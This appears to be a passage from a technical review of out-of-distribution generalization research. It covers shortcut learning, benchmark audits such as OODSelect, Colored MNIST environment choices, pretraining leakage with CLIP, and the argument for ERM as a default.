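| −1 | 84.1% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

At m = 1, the shortcut has lost half its strength, but both models that use it still beat the one that ignores it. The model with weight 2 falls behind the invariant model only when m drops below about 0.62. Extra noise can also make it fall behind, but if m stays at 2, the variance of the noise in the spurious feature has to exceed 6. Models that use the shortcut can therefore still do better on a dataset with a large, genuine shift.

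Many datasets also contain diversity shift, where the test data contain kinds of images absent from training. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes this from correlation shift, where a feature's link to the label changes. Colored MNIST has correlation shift. PACS, which contains different styles of image, mainly has diversity shift, so a network that has never seen a sketch may fail on its sketches without having learned any shortcut.

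Accuracy on the line is also an imperfect sign that a dataset lacks a harmful shift, because it depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose two models both give the spurious feature a weight of 2, but one measures the invariant feature with more noise (variance 4). Their accuracies are 98.7% and 96.1% in training, and 67.3% and 63.8% at m = 0. The model that is better in training is still better after the shift, although both do far worse than a model that ignores the spurious feature. If all the models rely on the spurious feature to a similar degree, their accuracies can lie on a rising line even when the shift is harmful.

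### What the audit found

Salaudeen and colleagues applied their conditions to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. All but a few showed accuracy on the line and so failed as tests of robustness to shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the team also found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a set of two million public comments from news sites, so the concern applies to text as well. To build better tests, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change how the data are generated.

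Rearranging a dataset can show what its ordinary version does not test. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) did this with PACS in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*. They reduced the task to two classes: "urban" (dogs, guitars, houses and people) and "non-urban" (elephants, giraffes and horses). In one environment, the urban images are cartoons and the non-urban images are paintings. The second swaps these styles, and the third contains only photographs.

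ERM scored 97.6% on the photographs but only 31.2% and 42.8% on the other two environments, where random guessing would score 50%. It had learned to use style as a shortcut. That shortcut isn't available in the ordinary version of PACS, where every style contains every class, so ERM's high average there doesn't show whether it would use one.

One version of Salaudeen and Koyejo's method scored between 62.3% and 65.0% in all three environments. They take this stability as a sign that it learned something general. But in one environment, IRM with settings chosen on test data scored 62.8%, exactly matching their method. Both models could have got this score by always predicting the more common class, which would give stable results without learning anything useful.

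### Failures hidden in an average

An average over a whole test environment can hide groups of examples on which the shortcut does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the training environments, with different architectures, starting weights and settings.
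2. Record each model's accuracy on familiar data, and whether it classifies each shifted example correctly.
3. For a chosen subset size, search for the shifted examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are too many subsets to check them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their total near the chosen subset size.

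The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The percentages follow from the counts.

| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest subset | Share | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
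| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over all the shifted examples and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. For Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it falls from 0.89 to −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The images left out of that subset, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight, look like the training data. The selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures.

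The two correlations for the X-rays are compatible because a negative correlation shows the direction of the change in accuracy but not its size, so large gains on a few examples can outweigh small losses on many. For example, if a better model gains 20 points on 23% of the examples and loses 2 points on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points.

### Whether the search creates the pattern it finds

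OODSelect searches for examples on which better models do worse. With thousands of examples to choose from, it could find some by chance for any fixed set of models. Step 4 guards against this by using separate models, since chance patterns should not carry over to new models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which the models used for the search and for the final test came from different architecture families. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

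They also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, and those least similar to the training images usually had a positive one. The small size of the PACS subset is also reassuring, because a search that could produce the pattern in any dataset should have found a larger subset.

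These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite the near-zero correlation for the most misclassified examples as evidence against this. That evidence is limited, because almost every model gets those examples wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate. Label errors are common enough to matter in some of these datasets. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, discarded 12% of the images in VLCS when cleaning it, because those images came from a group with too many wrong labels.

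The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 examples, every model gets 700 right, better models do better on 270, and better models do worse on 30. The 700 and the 30 together form a subset that shows a negative correlation and covers 73% of the data, but only the 30 cause the correlation. The 77% for the chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients whom a shortcut harms.

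It would help to know what the selected examples have in common, but the evidence so far is modest. In the X-ray subset, 68% of the images are labeled with a less common condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the shifted images. For the photographs, the researchers had AI models describe what distinguishes the selected images. The descriptions included "frost" and "motion blur" for Terra Incognita, which are plausible, but also "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which consists of ordinary photographs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions were unreliable and add that people may be unable to perceive some shortcuts.

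### How one more environment changes the verdict

The choice of environments can matter as much as the choice of examples. Salaudeen and Koyejo added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST, in which either 30% or 80% of the images had the wrong colour. The table gives accuracy in the original reversed environment (90% wrong colours) after training on all the others, with settings chosen using test data. GroupDRO minimizes the error in the worst training environment. The second column is calculated from the proportions of wrong colours.

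| Added environment | Accuracy of colour in pooled training data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 49.7% | 26.0% |
| 30% wrong colours | 80% | 16.3% | 43.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% |
| 80% wrong colours | 63% | 52.6% | 51.7% | 59.4% | 71.4% |

IRM leads ERM by about 24 points without the extra environment, but ERM is slightly ahead with the 80% environment. ERM's worst accuracy over the environments is 35 points below its median in the original version, 57 points below with the 30% environment and 9 points below with the 80% one.

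The second column probably explains most of this. In the pooled training data, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape (75%) in the first two rows but not in the last, where ERM is therefore more likely to use shape.

However, ERM still performed poorly, scoring between 52.6% and 67.0% across the four environments, well below the accuracy achievable from shape. The gap is smaller partly because ERM's accuracy in the three ordinary environments fell from the 73% to 75% it scored when the added environment had 30% wrong colours.

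The same issue arises in natural datasets, where it is harder to see. If a shortcut fails at one training hospital because its equipment differs, ERM may do well at every test hospital. If that hospital were left out of training, the same dataset could appear to show that an invariance method is needed.

### What pretraining contributes

Most models in these comparisons start from weights pretrained on a much larger collection of images. If that collection includes sketches and cartoons, a test environment of sketches is not really new to the model. A good score may then come from the pretraining rather than from anything the method learned by comparing environments.

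Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, looked for this effect in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They compared training only the last layer, which keeps the pretrained features unchanged, with training the whole network. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave higher average accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, the two were about equal when tested on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but training only the last layer did much worse on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%).

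Yu, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as information about the test data leaking in through ImageNet. The advantage of training only the last layer disappeared when they used pretraining without labels. With one such method, training only the last layer gave 43.4% accuracy on OfficeHome, against 57.3% for training the whole network. Leakage may not be the only cause, because training the whole network can also damage useful features. Either way, much of the accuracy on photographs comes from pretraining.

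Web-scale pretraining makes the problem larger. Teterwak and colleagues studied methods that start from the image-text network CLIP. Before any further training, they scored how closely CLIP matched each test image in five DomainBed datasets to its label. They removed images with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text. They then divided the remaining images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. The table gives average accuracy.

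| Model | Well matched | Poorly matched | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Reference trained on all environments | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

ERM made CLIP less accurate, and CORAL did no better. CLIPood, the best single method overall, is designed to stay close to the pretrained model. It scores about 6 points below the reference on well-matched images and 19 points below it on poorly matched ones. The reference also loses 15 points on the poorly matched images, so they are harder in general, but difficulty alone does not explain why the gap triples.

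On PACS, CLIP reached 97.0% without using any data from the training environments, so a high score there is little evidence that a method learned from them. Terra Incognita is still difficult, with CLIP scoring 33.2% and CLIPood 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for the reference.

Pretraining also complicates the search for hidden failures. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested pretrained vision-language models on the subsets OODSelect had chosen, the correlations, previously negative, ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness. These models had no special training on the familiar environments, so images from those environments and the selected images may be equally new to them. Both sets are also public, so both may have been in the pretraining data.

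### The case for ERM as the default

If natural shifts seldom make shortcuts harmful, ERM is a sensible default, because discarding a feature that stays reliable only lowers accuracy. Nastl and Hardt's results support this. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their conservative method discards useful information when the worst case does not occur, and that ERM may be enough in many settings.

Calling a dataset "misspecified" also assumes that its purpose is to test robustness to shortcuts. A sample of real hospitals is a fair test of how a model will do in another hospital of the same kind, whether or not any shortcut stops working there. Datasets chosen because accuracy on the line fails on them can show which methods resist shortcuts, but not how often users will meet such shifts.

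Which model is more accurate on average depends on how often the reversal happens. In the numerical example, the model with weight 2 is 6.9 points more accurate than the invariant model at m = 1 and 51.4 points less accurate at m = −1. If every new environment had one of these two values of m, the model with weight 2 would have the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than about 12% of them had m = −1.

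A user of ERM would also want a warning when a shortcut is about to fail. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting, without labels, which models will be accurate on new data. One of the better methods measures how often models agree with each other. Its predictions had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.93 on NICO++, where the backgrounds change, but −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where the test group was ill women. On the last two datasets, it tended to rank less accurate models higher. The CheXpert result is based on only 30 models, but most of the other methods also did badly there.

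Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors do far more harm than others. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could score well in many hospitals where treated patients make up most of the positive cases, but still miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis.
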